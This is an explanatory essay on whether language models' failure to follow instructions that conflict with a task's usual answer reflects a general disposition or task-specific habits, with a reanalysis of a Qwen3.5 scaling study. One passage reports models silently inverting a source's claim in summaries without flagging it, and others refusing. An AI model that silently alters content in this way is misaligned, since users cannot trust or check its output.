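# Whether language models' resistance to conflicting instructions is task-specific or a general disposition

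## What it means for a model to resist a conflicting instruction

A large language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most models in public use have extra training to follow written instructions, and they usually do so for ordinary requests. They do less well when an instruction conflicts with the usual goal of a familiar task. For example, a model may choose the right option when told to choose a wrong one, or report a review's actual sentiment when told to report the opposite.

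A question from *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (Lim and Lim, 2025) illustrates the pattern. It asks which structure collects urine in the body and offers the bladder (A), the kidney (B), the ureter (C) and the urethra (D). Suppose a model gets a standard instruction, meaning one that asks for the usual goal of the task, which here is to pick the correct option. It answers A. Then the question and options stay the same, but a non-standard instruction replaces the first line and clearly asks for something else, which here is to pick an incorrect option. The model still answers A, although B, C or D would have followed the instruction.

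Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, observed this outcome when they gave paired instructions of this kind to five sizes of the Qwen3.5 model. The smallest one repeated the correct option most of the time. The second A may be specific to multiple-choice questions, or it may reflect a general tendency of the model that would also appear if somebody asked for twice the answer to a sum.

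### Where the usual answer comes from

Developers build language models in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The model gains a great deal of knowledge this way, but it is learning to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a request may not be a response to it. *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-3, which could handle a new task after seeing a few worked examples but could not follow arbitrary instructions without further training.

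Instruction tuning closes this gap. *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (Lou, Zhang and Yin, 2023) describes how developers take many different tasks, join a written instruction to each input, and continue training the model on the desired outputs. Many developers then add reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a second model to predict their preferences. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

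Requests for wrong answers are rare in training data. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark paper from researchers at ByteDance and three Chinese universities, argues that the people who write training responses follow an idealised pattern of correct, fluent and tidily formatted answers. The trained model then has trouble departing from that pattern, which the paper calls "cognitive inertia". This explanation is plausible but not well established, because it rests mainly on the researchers' own experience with annotation teams. Some habits may also predate instruction tuning. Lim and Lim found that models handle certain styles of option label much better than others, and they trace that bias back to the base models.

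A task default is the response a model gives when it performs a familiar task in the usual way, whatever the exact origin of that response. For the urine question, the default is A. A standard instruction also asks for A, so a model that reads the instruction carefully and a model that ignores it give the same answer. An early paper by Li, Yan and colleagues, *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation* (2023), pointed out that a model can do well on familiar instructions without being good at following instructions, because it may be relying on memorised responses. Only an instruction that conflicts with the default can show whether the model is following it.

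### Four things that look like resistance

A model resists a non-standard instruction when it produces the task's default output instead of what the instruction asked for. The term describes the output and doesn't imply intention. Several other failures produce similar scores, so comparisons of resistance across tasks have to exclude them.

When a model doesn't know the correct answer to a question, a scorer can mistake compliance for resistance, or the reverse. Suppose a model usually answers "kidney" to the urine question, where the correct answer is "bladder". Asked for an incorrect option, it switches to "bladder". A scorer with an answer key records a failure, even though the model changed its answer as the instruction required. Another model might answer "kidney" both times, and the scorer would record compliance even though the model ignored the instruction.

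A wrong answer also doesn't always mean that the model lacks the knowledge. When Lim and Lim labelled the options with ordinary numbers, their models averaged 63.06% on a large general-knowledge test. When they labelled the same questions' options with Roman numerals, the average was 32.62%. Lim and Lim counted only exact matches with the requested symbol, so a response in the wrong format scored zero even if the model knew the answer.

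A model can also attempt the change but make a mistake. If the answer to a sum is 7 and the instruction asks for twice the answer, printing 7 is resistance, while printing 16 is an arithmetic error. *KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tests models on small operations of this sort, such as printing the correct answer in capitals, printing it backwards, or adding one to it if it is a number. It automatically classifies roughly 80% of the errors as either knowledge errors, such as applying the change correctly to a wrong option, or instruction-following errors. But the instruction-following category includes both resistance, where the model prints the answer unchanged, and failed attempts, such as alternating capitals and small letters but starting with the wrong one.

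Even the simplest request in that benchmark produces more than one kind of failure. When asked to print the text of the correct option instead of its letter, the models lost about 20% of their accuracy on average. Some fell back on the default and kept printing the letter, while others failed without returning to the default, because they produced a chain of reasoning and never reached a final answer.

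Misreading is harder to rule out. A model that misses the "in" of "incorrect" will give the same answer, A, as a model that registers the word but gives the default anyway. Early work tended to treat the problem as one of comprehension. *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (2022) paired requests for a correct answer with requests for an incorrect one and, as its title shows, framed the failures as a matter of understanding. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) separates comprehension from compliance because a forbidden response can become less likely without disappearing, which suggests that the prohibition had some effect.

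Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on this point in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* They took questions that a model had answered correctly, inserted a "not" (what is *not* the capital of Spain?), and asked again. Across eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the model repeated its original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. In the six open models, repetition was more common when the model had been more confident in the original answer. If the models were skipping over the "not", there would be no obvious reason for confidence to matter so much. The pattern fits better with models processing the negation but still giving a strongly preferred answer, though it does not rule out misreading in any particular case.

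Clearer wording reduces the risk that a model misreads the instruction. One of Farajidizaji and Raina's prompts told the model to determine the correct option, not select it, and select an incorrect one instead, which leaves little room for the model to miss the prefix in "incorrect". Any measured rate of resistance probably still includes some misreadings, because the output alone cannot show whether a model resisted the instruction or misread it.

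Open refusal is the easiest of the four to recognise, provided that the experiment lets the model refuse. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise documents whose central claim conflicted with what the models treat as true, and sorted the outputs into eight kinds. One kind is refusal. In another, which they call silent inversion, the summary states the opposite of the source without any sign that it has done so. On unsafe or socially sensitive material, a version of the open model Tulu-3 silently inverted the claim in 46.9% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1.3% and refused in 46.6%. A single failure rate would make the two models look similar, even though a user could catch nearly all of Claude's failures and hardly any of Tulu-3's.

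Their summaries were free text. In Farajidizaji and Raina's multiple-choice test, the researchers took whichever letter from A to D the model scored highest, so they recorded a letter even for a model that would have begun its reply with an apology. They handled sentiment the same way, with two permitted labels. On the arithmetic problems, the model could write freely, but the scorer extracted only the last number in the response, so an open objection that ended with the original answer would count as plain resistance.

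### Counting it

Farajidizaji and Raina use three measures, all scored against the original correct answer. Standard accuracy is the share of items a model gets right under the standard instruction. Non-standard accuracy is the share on which it still gives that correct answer under the non-standard instruction, so a high value is bad. The third is the Instruction-Following Failure Rate, or IFFR, which applies the same test only to items the model got right in the first place:

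$$\text{IFFR} = P(\text{non-standard answer} = \text{truth} \mid \text{standard answer} = \text{truth})$$

If a model gets 80 of 100 items right under the standard instruction, and 60 of those 80 answers stay the same under the non-standard instruction, its IFFR is 60/80, or 75%. The calculation excludes the 20 items the model got wrong under the standard instruction.

They do count toward non-standard accuracy, which causes a problem. If the model switches from its wrong answer to the right one by chance on 5 of those 20 items, its non-standard accuracy is 65%. The table compares this model with two others that repeat all their correct answers and never reach a new one by chance.

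| Invented model | Right under standard instruction | Of those, unchanged | Right only under non-standard instruction | Non-standard accuracy | IFFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 60 | 5 | 65% | 75% |
| Second | 65 | 65 | 0 | 65% | 100% |
| Third | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20% | 100% |

The first two models have the same non-standard accuracy, although one changed a quarter of its correct answers and the other changed none. The third model ignored the instruction every time it knew the correct answer. Its non-standard accuracy is the lowest only because it knew fewer correct answers, so that figure alone makes it look like the most obedient of the three.

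IFFR removes that confusion, but a low IFFR does not always mean compliance. In the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, where the output must be one of a few labels, any answer other than the true one satisfies the non-standard instruction, so an IFFR of 10% means 90% compliance on the items counted. In the doubling task, a model that returns 16 instead of 14 has neither resisted nor complied, but IFFR shows only that it did not resist. An older measure would catch this mistake: the Match Ratio in *ChEF* (2023), a framework for evaluating models that handle images as well as text. It checks whether the new answer is the one the instruction should have produced from the model's original answer, whether or not that original answer was right. This works when the instruction allows exactly one new answer, as doubling does, but not when it asks for any incorrect option, because three answers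 would then satisfy it.

Farajidizaji and Raina slightly overstate how comparable IFFR is across models of very different competence, because each model is graded on its own selection of items. A weak model's selection will lean towards easy questions and include some lucky guesses, since guessing gets a four-option item right a quarter of the time. If models repeat themselves more on answers they are confident about, as Yoon and colleagues found, part of the difference in IFFR between two models could come from which items passed the filter. IFFR is still much better than non-standard accuracy for comparing tasks.

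### Two explanations, and what depends on them

On the task-specific explanation, the second A mostly reflects the task or the kind of instruction. Training may have made choosing the correct letter such a strong habit that a one-line instruction rarely changes it, while the same model doubles a number without difficulty. Its rate of resistance on one task would then be a poor predictor of its rate on another.

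The other explanation is a general disposition, meaning that some models would fall back on the default more than others across many kinds of unusual requests, and more than we would expect from their size and ability. We have to account for size and ability because small models might resist everywhere just because they are small. Both explanations can be partly true, and separating them is a statistical problem.

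People who build tests in this area sometimes assume, without argument, that resistance to conflicting instructions is a general disposition. *Inverse IFEval* concedes that many of its instructions have little practical use, and defends them by comparison with IQ tests, whose puzzles people don't meet in daily life either. An IQ score is informative because people who do well on one kind of puzzle tend to do well on the others. The comparison therefore assumes that models that drop one default also tend to drop others, which is the point in dispute.

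Zahraei and colleagues mention a program that extracts information from clinical notes and should preserve the symptoms a patient reported even when they conflict with medical knowledge. A hospital choosing a model for that job would want to know how often it will write down what is medically normal instead, without flagging the change. Multiple-choice tests are easy to run and score by computer. If resistance is a general disposition, a poor result on such a test suggests that the model will also handle clinical notes poorly. If resistance is task-specific, the hospital learns very little until it tests the model on notes. The problem is worse for people who run small models on their own machines, because they often cannot switch to a larger one.

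Whether the resistance is general also affects how developers can fix it. Yoon and colleagues reduced failures on negated questions by training models to shift further from an original answer the more confident they had been in it. Suppose a developer applies that training and the model stops naming Madrid. If a general disposition caused the failure, the developer might reasonably hope for improvement on doubled sums and reversed sentiment too. If not, the developer has to train and test the model on each kind of request separately, and users will still make requests that the training didn't cover.

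## What each explanation predicts

The claim that resistance appears on every kind of task needs different evidence from the claim that the same models resist on every task. A benchmark that finds resistance on every task supports the first claim but doesn't establish the second, because different models could be resisting each time.

Only a ranking of the models that stays stable across tasks is evidence for a general disposition that differs between models. The hospital would also need such a ranking before it could use a multiple-choice test to choose a model for clinical notes.

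### Resistance as a sum

Suppose several models each take several tasks, and an experimenter records an IFFR (the share of correct answers that stay the same under the non-standard instruction) for every combination. Each score can then be written as a sum:

$$y_{mt} = \mu + a_m + b_t + c_{mt} + e_{mt}$$

Here $y_{mt}$ is the resistance of model $m$ on task $t$, and the five parts are:

- $\mu$, the overall level, which is the average over all models and tasks.
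- $a_m$, the model effect, which is how far model $m$ lies above or below that average across all the tasks.
- $b_t$, the task effect, which is how far task $t$ lies above or below the average across all the models.
- $c_{mt}$, the model-by-task interaction, which is the extra resistance (or lack of it) that this particular model shows on this particular task.
- $e_{mt}$, the noise that comes from the wording of the instruction and the items that happened to be in the test.

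Suppose a model scores 75% on reversing sentiment. That score might be made up of 50 points for the overall level, 15 because the model resists a lot in general, 5 because most models resist on sentiment, and 8 because this model has particular trouble with sentiment, minus 3 for noise.

The overall level is constant. The other four parts vary, and if they are independent, their variances add up to the total variance. The two explanations predict different divisions of that total. If resistance is a general disposition, the model effect accounts for a substantial share, even after we control for model size and ability. If resistance is task-specific, the model effect accounts for almost none of it, and the task effect and the interaction account for nearly all the variance that isn't noise.

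A large task effect is not evidence against a disposition. Suppose four models score 15 and 5 points above the average and 5 and 15 points below it on every task, and the task averages are 80, 60, 40 and 20%. The task effect then accounts for 80% of the variation and the model effect for 20%, but the models rank in the same order on every task. Some of the task effect may also come from the scoring, because a model that answers at random will repeat the correct option on a quarter of four-option questions and the correct label on half of two-label ones, but will almost never repeat the answer to a sum. Telling the two explanations apart requires comparing the model effect with the interaction between model and task.

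Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, fitted a sum of this form to ratings of words. Ten open models rated more than 100,000 words on scales such as arousal and concreteness, five times each. On average, differences between words that all the models agreed on accounted for 32.1% of the variance, and the interaction between model and word accounted for 16.9%. Their terms are confusing here because they call the shared word effect "Trait" and a model's overall offset "Bias", and they locate a model's individuality in the interaction. For resistance, a general disposition would appear as the overall offset, so that offset isn't a bias to remove.

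The interaction also had some structure. A model's unusual ratings on thirteen scales helped predict its unusual rating on the fourteenth, and were better predictors than other models' unusual ratings. An interaction can therefore be a real property of a model without being a general tendency to score high or low.

Telling the interaction apart from noise is harder. With only one score for each model on each task, $c_{mt}$ and $e_{mt}$ are inseparable, because an unexpected score could come from either. The experimenter has to repeat the measurement with new wordings and new items. The noise can be large for small models. *Measured or Real?* (2026) reports the accuracy of 15 models on one set of science questions under 32 versions of the prompt. Wording explained 71% of the variance in accuracy between versions for Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and the number of worked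 examples in the prompt explained 73% for its successor, Qwen2.5-0.5B.

If an experimenter writes only one instruction per task, a small model may happen to have trouble with the wording of the one for sentiment. That trouble counts as interaction between model and task, so resistance looks more task-specific than it is. Using several wordings per task would fix this, as long as they all mean the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explicitly requires that the versions keep the task, the answer format and the scoring fixed. "Select an incorrect option" and "determine the correct option, then select a different one" arguably don't meet this requirement, because the longer instruction also gives the model a procedure.

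Another way to check whether an interaction is real is to test whether it helps predict held-back answers, which noise can't do. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) applies this check to 100 models' answers to ordinary benchmark questions. Adding an interaction to the overall model and item effects reduced prediction error by about 6%, a modest gain that appeared in all ten data splits.

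### Two invented tables

The numbers below are invented IFFRs, in per cent, for four models on four tasks. In this table the models keep the same order throughout:

| Same order | Wrong option | Opposite sentiment | Doubled sum | Reversed text | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 50 + 30 |
| Model B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 50 + 10 |
| Model C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 50 − 10 |
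| Model D | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 50 − 30 |
| Task average | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | |

In this one the order changes from task to task:

| Shuffled order | Wrong option | Opposite sentiment | Doubled sum | Reversed text | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| Model B | 60 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| Model C | 40 | 20 | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| Model D | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 50 |
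| Task average | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | |

Every task averages 50% in both tables, so the task averages alone can't distinguish them. But the model effect accounts for all of the variation in the same-order table, while in the shuffled table it is zero and, assuming no noise, the interaction between model and task accounts for all of the variation.

The two tables differ in the correlation between each pair of tasks, which measures whether the models that score high on one task also score high on the other. In the same-order table, all six correlations are 1. In the shuffled table, two are 0.6, two are −0.6 and two are −1, with a mean of about −0.33. A hospital that tested only the wrong-option task would choose Model D in both cases. Model D is also the best choice for every other task in the same-order table, but in the shuffled table it resists on 80% of the reversed-text items, more than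 any other model.

Real data are unlikely to produce a mean correlation of −0.33, though. That is the lowest possible mean for four tasks with equal spread, and the invented numbers produce it because they give every model the same average. If resistance on each task were unrelated to resistance on the others, the mean correlation would be close to zero.

A correlation near zero can also come from a task that barely separates the models. If every model complies with the doubling instruction at least 98% of the time, the remaining differences are mostly noise, so the task won't correlate with any other. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), which compares models' self-reports with their behavior, checks for this problem by counting the scores at the floor or ceiling of each scale. It also measures separately how consistently the models can be ranked and how much of the variance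 lies between them. The same checks make sense for resistance, because a low correlation between two tasks is evidence against a general disposition only if both tasks separate the models.

### Size as a common cause

Suppose Models A to D in the same-order table have 1, 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size). Resistance then falls by 20 points each time size triples, so we could predict a model's whole row from its size. The models differ consistently, but there is no separate disposition to explain, because size accounts for the differences on all the tasks. If instead all four models had 9 billion parameters and did equally well under standard instructions, the same numbers would be good evidence for a disposition. We can't distinguish these cases using the table alone. Testing several sizes of a single model family wouldn't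 help either, because every change of model would also be a change of size.

This explanation is plausible because ordinary test scores follow the pattern it predicts. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics. All the correlations were positive, with a mean of 0.73, and a single general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Measures that developers describe as measuring something other than ability can follow the same pattern. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that many AI safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability and training compute.

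A general factor of this kind summarizes correlations and may not correspond to any one thing inside the models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, takes this distinction from the dispute over human intelligence. Test scores can be correlated because one underlying capacity drives them, or simply because later models are better at everything. A general factor of resistance could likewise have either explanation.

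To control for a suspected cause, researchers can predict each model's score from it and correlate the residuals. Krakauer did this with release date, using five benchmarks and 19 models. One dimension accounted for 90% of the variance in the raw scores and 77% after he removed the trend over time. Correlations between the adjusted scores still averaged 0.71. So something beyond release date connected the benchmarks, although 19 models is a small sample and Krakauer treats the results as provisional.

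Adjusting for size can remove too little. In Ilić and Gignac's data, parameter count correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, so a simple adjustment for size would remove about 29% of the factor's variance and leave about 71%. If ability also affects resistance, resistance could still correlate across tasks after this adjustment, even without a general disposition. The definition of a disposition therefore includes ability as well as size, and the experimenter needs a measure of ability from standard instructions.

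Such a control can also remove too much. In *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models*, Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues (2026) tested 45 models that read images of documents on 13 tasks, such as transcribing a page or answering questions about a table. The mean correlation between tasks was 0.66, but it dropped to 0.09 when they controlled for overall model quality, which they measured by performance on the same tasks. They read this as evidence that the tasks measure separate skills, which is reasonable for their purpose. But an experimenter who controlled for a model's average resistance in the same way would remove the effect of a general disposition and then wrongly conclude that the disposition didn't exist.

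Removing an average also pushes the remaining correlations below zero, for the same reason that the shuffled table gives −0.33. With five equally spread tasks, removing their common average forces a mean correlation of −0.25. When Krakauer removed the general factor from his five benchmarks, the remaining correlations averaged −0.24. This is close to what the arithmetic alone would produce, so it is weak evidence about whether models trade one ability for another, and it is more informative to look at which pairs stay positive.

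### Clusters of related tasks

After Krakauer removed the general factor, two pairs of tests were still positively correlated. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science, the two hardest tests, correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming at 0.53. Gabburo and colleagues also found that tasks of the same kind remained correlated after their adjustment.

Resistance might divide in the same way. The shuffled table has this pattern, with a correlation of 0.6 between the wrong-option and opposite-sentiment tasks and 0.6 between the doubled-sum and reversed-text tasks. In the first pair, the model picks from a short list of labels and must avoid the true one, while in the second it must work out the usual answer and then change it. A model could be bad at avoiding a true label and good at changing an answer, and its average across all four tasks would not show the difference.

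This mixed case is easy to miss because it can look like either of the simpler explanations. An experimenter who chose three label-picking tasks would find high correlations and report a general disposition, while one who took a single task from each of several clusters would find low correlations and report that resistance is task-specific. Both would have measured correctly, but detecting the clusters requires at least two tasks of each kind. The experimenter should decide on the kinds beforehand, because almost any table of correlations contains some grouping that looks sensible afterwards.

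### Five results that could tell them apart

Besides measuring correlations, experimenters can change something and see which tasks it affects, look for signals inside the model, or train the model on one task and test it on others. The table shows what each explanation predicts in its pure form.

| Explanation | Correlations between tasks | Same, after allowing for size and ability | Effect of one change on all tasks | Shared internal signals | Training against resistance on one task |
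|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General disposition | Positive | Still positive | Resistance moves the same way on every task | One signal tracks resistance on every task | Resistance falls on other tasks too |
| Task-specific | Near zero | Near zero | Effects differ from task to task | Each task has its own signal | Resistance falls on the trained task only |
| Common cause, such as size | Positive | Near zero | All tasks move if the change affects the cause | Signals of ability may be shared, with no separate one for resistance | Resistance falls elsewhere only if ability improves |
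| Clusters of tasks | Positive within a cluster, near zero between clusters | Same pattern | Tasks in one cluster move together | Signals are shared within a cluster | Resistance falls within the cluster |

Raw correlations cannot separate a disposition from a common cause. The adjusted ones can, provided that the adjustment uses the right measures.

A change that improves resistance on every task is weaker evidence of a general disposition than it looks, because this can also happen when resistance depends entirely on the combination of model and task. Suppose a clearer prompt lowers every number in the shuffled table by 15 points. Every task improves by the same amount, but the mean correlation is still −0.33 because only the overall level has changed. A change that helps on one task and hurts on another is more informative, since it is hard to explain if a single tendency governs both.

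A study of personality gives an idea of what good evidence from internal signals would look like. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for patterns of activity inside an 8-billion-parameter model that differed between, for example, agreeable and disagreeable reactions to the same situation. When they strengthened or weakened those patterns, the model's choices in a separate set of situations shifted accordingly. For resistance, the equivalent would be a signal found on multiple-choice questions that also controls whether the model doubles a sum. Finding such a signal in one model would show that the tasks share some machinery in that model, but not that models differ in how strong the signal is.

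In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) increased one tendency at a time in a model and measured how much the others changed. Training on reference answers and reinforcement learning changed the other tendencies in different ways. Some of the changes, which they call drift, had nothing to do with the tendency they were targeting. If a developer trains a model to pick wrong options on request and it then gets better at doubling sums, the improvement could be drift. To check, the developer needs a comparison model that went through similar training on something unrelated. Testing a single training method is also not enough to conclude whether resistance transfers.

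The columns can support different explanations even when all the results are correct. If all models shared one mechanism that caused resistance on every task, and it were equally strong in all of them, training against it would transfer widely. But resistance on one task would not correlate with resistance on another across models, because correlations depend on differences between models. A developer trying to fix a model would care about the transfer, while a hospital choosing between models would care about the correlations.

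### Traits, states and error

Psychologists had a similar argument about people. In the 1930s, Gordon Allport described traits as tendencies that persist across situations, even when they produce different actions in each. Walter Mischel later objected that behaviour depends mainly on the situation. Seymour Epstein provided part of the answer. *Change is Hard* (2026), a study of people who play several games, recounts his finding that people look much more consistent when researchers average their behaviour over many occasions.

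The same arithmetic applies to models. If scores on single tasks correlate at only 0.2, an average over ten tasks will correlate at about 0.71 with an average over ten others. But a correlation of 0.2 means that a model's score on one task accounts for 4% of the variance in scores on another. A weak disposition could therefore be useful for comparing models overall but nearly useless to a hospital choosing a model for one task.

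Latent state-trait theory, which Rolf Steyer and colleagues developed, turns the argument into a sum. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, write it as

$$\text{observed behaviour} = \text{trait} + \text{state} + \text{error}$$

The trait is stable for each person, the state is specific to that person in a particular context, and the error is measurement noise. The trait corresponds to the model effect in the sum for resistance. The intraclass correlation is the trait's share of the total variance. Harry and colleagues estimated this share at 26 to 28%, using three Reddit posts by each of 1,667 people.

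*Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) points out that a low share like that one can arise because everybody changes in the same way between situations or because each person changes in their own way. For resistance, the first is the task effect and the second is the interaction, so the calculation separates them. The paper also shows how much noise can matter. Using the same Reddit data, and correcting for having only three posts per person, it puts the trait share at about 1% for the five main personality traits. Small tables of models have a similar problem. In a four-by-four table of random numbers, differences between the models' averages would still account for a fifth of the variation on average.

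Both papers concern people, either real users or characters that a model plays. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) ask the question about models themselves. They had five models choose between countries while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such setting. On subjective questions, such as which country has better "vibes", the models differed in whether they favoured richer or poorer regions, but all five moved towards poorer regions when writing a video script, which resembles a task effect. Changing the setting affected the choices far more than paraphrasing the question did, so a preference that stays the same when the question is reworded may still change with the task.

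One weakness of the comparison with personality is the small number of models. Trhlik and colleagues studied five and Kriegmair and Wulff studied ten, while personality researchers can recruit hundreds of people. Models are also related to one another. Ilić and Gignac kept 591 of 3,862 models, largely because so many were slight variations on others. Five versions of one base model may all resist in the same way because they inherited the same tendencies, so counting them as five independent cases would exaggerate the evidence. Krakauer notes that even separate developers train on overlapping text. Gabburo and colleagues found that a model's family accounted for more of the variance in its scores than its parameter count did, so an apparent model effect could largely be a family effect.

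People also have good and bad days, which psychologists count as part of a person's state. A model with fixed parameters has no equivalent. An experimenter can start it afresh for every question, and if it always produces the most probable next token, it will give essentially the same answer to the same question each time. Even so, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, found that models' scores on personality questionnaires varied more between sittings than people's did, and changed when the questions were reworded. By contrast, Ilić and Gignac's tests, with a median of 300 items, had extremely high internal consistency. Random sampling of tokens and sensitivity to wording can account for much of that difference, since their effects tend to average out over a long test.

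Every model can take every item under every wording without getting tired or remembering its last answer, so an experimenter can reduce the noise term almost at will by rerunning the models. But the estimate of the model effect depends on the number of unrelated models, which extra runs don't increase.

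## The three-task experiment with opposite instructions

Most experiments on conflicting instructions use a single kind of task, so they can't show whether the resistance they find is specific to that task or general to the model. Farajidizaji and Raina used three kinds to tell these apart, and concluded that resistance is general. Their results fit in a table much like the invented ones above, so the conclusion can be checked. The results support it less well than Farajidizaji and Raina claim, and in one place contradict it.

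### What the models had to do

All five models belong to the Qwen3.5 family and have 0.8, 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters (written 0.8B to 27B). They share an architecture and a post-training recipe. Farajidizaji and Raina used one family so they could attribute differences in behaviour to size rather than training data.

The multiple-choice items came from RACE-Middle (1,436 reading questions from middle-school English exams, each with a passage), ARC-Challenge (1,165 school science questions) and OpenBookQA (500 elementary science questions). For sentiment, the models classified 3,276 short informal texts from Multi-class Sentiment, 1,066 snippets of film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and 197 sentences of financial news from FinancialPhraseBank. Farajidizaji and Raina dropped the neutral texts so that the sentiment of each remaining text had a clear opposite. The arithmetic task used 355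 short word problems from MAWPS, 1,218 from ASDiv and 180 from MultiArith.

Each model received every item under three standard and three non-standard wordings, which differed only in the first line of the prompt. On the science questions, the shortest non-standard wording told the model to answer "incorrectly", and the longest spelled out the steps. The non-standard sentiment wordings asked for the opposite label. The non-standard arithmetic wordings asked for twice the answer, in two cases by calling the answer x and asking for 2x.

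The experimenters used greedy decoding, so the model always chose its most probable next token. They also switched off Qwen's thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The multiple-choice and sentiment results depended only on the model's first token, and in the arithmetic prompt the experimenters told the model to return only the final answer, without explanation. The results therefore describe answers given with little or no written reasoning.

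### The rates

The table gives the IFFR in per cent, averaged over the three wordings. Each row marked "average" is the simple mean of the three datasets above it.

| Dataset | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-Middle | 95.7 | 98.0 | 80.7 | 25.1 | 4.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.8 | 92.1 | 36.1 | 20.1 | 0.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 70.6 | 83.6 | 30.8 | 15.7 | 1.4 |
| **Multiple-choice average** | 82.0 | 91.2 | 49.2 | 20.3 | 2.0 |
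| Multi-class Sentiment | 95.7 | 89.8 | 29.5 | 20.0 | 2.7 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 93.6 | 84.1 | 36.8 | 49.9 | 8.6 |
| FinancialPhraseBank | 97.7 | 94.1 | 32.5 | 57.3 | 2.4 |
| **Sentiment average** | 95.7 | 89.3 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 4.6 |
| MAWPS | 60.8 | 24.2 | 25.2 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| ASDiv | 60.1 | 24.2 | 29.7 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| MultiArith | 60.7 | 21.5 | 19.9 | 5.2 | 17.7 |
| **Arithmetic average** | 60.6 | 23.3 | 25.0 | 5.2 | 8.3 |

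The smallest model labelled between 82% and 93% of the sentiment texts correctly under the standard instruction, and it kept the correct label on nearly all of those texts when instructed to give the opposite one. The 27B model almost always changed its answer, except on MultiArith.

On Multi-class Sentiment, the 27B model's non-standard accuracy was 10%, although its IFFR was only 2.7%. About three quarters of that 10% came from texts the model had originally labelled wrongly, where reversing the label as instructed produced the true one.

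### Does the pattern show a general property?

Farajidizaji and Raina argue that the pattern's consistency across tasks indicates "a general property of instruction following" rather than a quirk of one format. They are more cautious in their abstract, where they say that the improvement with size does not hold consistently for every task and dataset.

The averages seem at first to support the stronger statement. When we divide the variation among the fifteen averages as described in the previous section, the model effect accounts for 71%, the task effect for 15%, and the interaction and noise together for 14%. The multiple-choice and sentiment averages correlate at 0.93 across the five models.

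Model size is the obvious common cause. The logarithm of the parameter count, which treats each doubling in size as an equal step, accounts for 96% of the model effect. Differences between models that size doesn't predict make up about 3% of the total variation. Holding log size constant lowers the correlation between multiple choice and sentiment from 0.93 to about 0.43. It also turns arithmetic's correlations with the other two tasks negative, from 0.73 with each to about −0.54 with multiple choice and −0.45 with sentiment.

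With only five models, all of the adjusted correlations are very imprecise. A rough 95% interval around the correlation of 0.43 runs from −0.9 to 0.98, so the data are compatible with a strong general disposition to resist, with no such disposition, and with models that resist more on one task resisting less on the other.

More fundamentally, the models differ in little except size. That makes sense for studying scale, but it means the study would probably have produced similar numbers whether or not models have a general disposition to resist. It does establish the weaker claim that small models resist on more than one kind of task.

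### Where the tasks part company

Between 4B and 9B, the multiple-choice average falls from 49% to 20% while the sentiment average rises from 33% to 42%. These opposite changes would be good evidence against a single tendency, but there are several reasons to doubt that they are reliable.

The rise depends on how much weight each dataset gets. On Multi-class Sentiment, by far the largest set, resistance fell from 29% to 20%. It rose on the two smaller sets, most on FinancialPhraseBank, which has only 197 items. If every correctly answered text counts equally, resistance on the sentiment task falls from 31% to 29%, so the reversal disappears.

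Wording also had a very large effect at this size. The 9B model's rate on FinancialPhraseBank has a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings, around a mean of 57%. Three percentages can only have that mean and spread if one is below about 7% and another is above about 84%. So one way of asking for the opposite sentiment worked nearly every time and another hardly ever worked, which makes the average a poor summary of both. Farajidizaji and Raina note that sensitivity to wording is greatest between 4B and 9B, where models go from ignoring the instruction to following it.

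The hardware changed at the same step. All the final multiple-choice runs went through DeepInfra, a company that hosts models. For the other two tasks, the experimenters ran the smaller models themselves and sent only the 9B and 27B models to DeepInfra. They could not control the numerical precision there. The 4B and 9B sentiment results therefore come from different set-ups, though this probably made little difference.

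A more convincing difference appears in the 2B model, which repeated 91% of its correct answers on multiple choice and 89% on sentiment, but only 23% on arithmetic. Farajidizaji and Raina overlook this in their discussion, where they write that the failure rates of the 0.8B and 2B models approach 100% and include doubling among the instructions these models ignore. The arithmetic failure rates they report are about 60% for the 0.8B model and between 21% and 24% for the 2B model.

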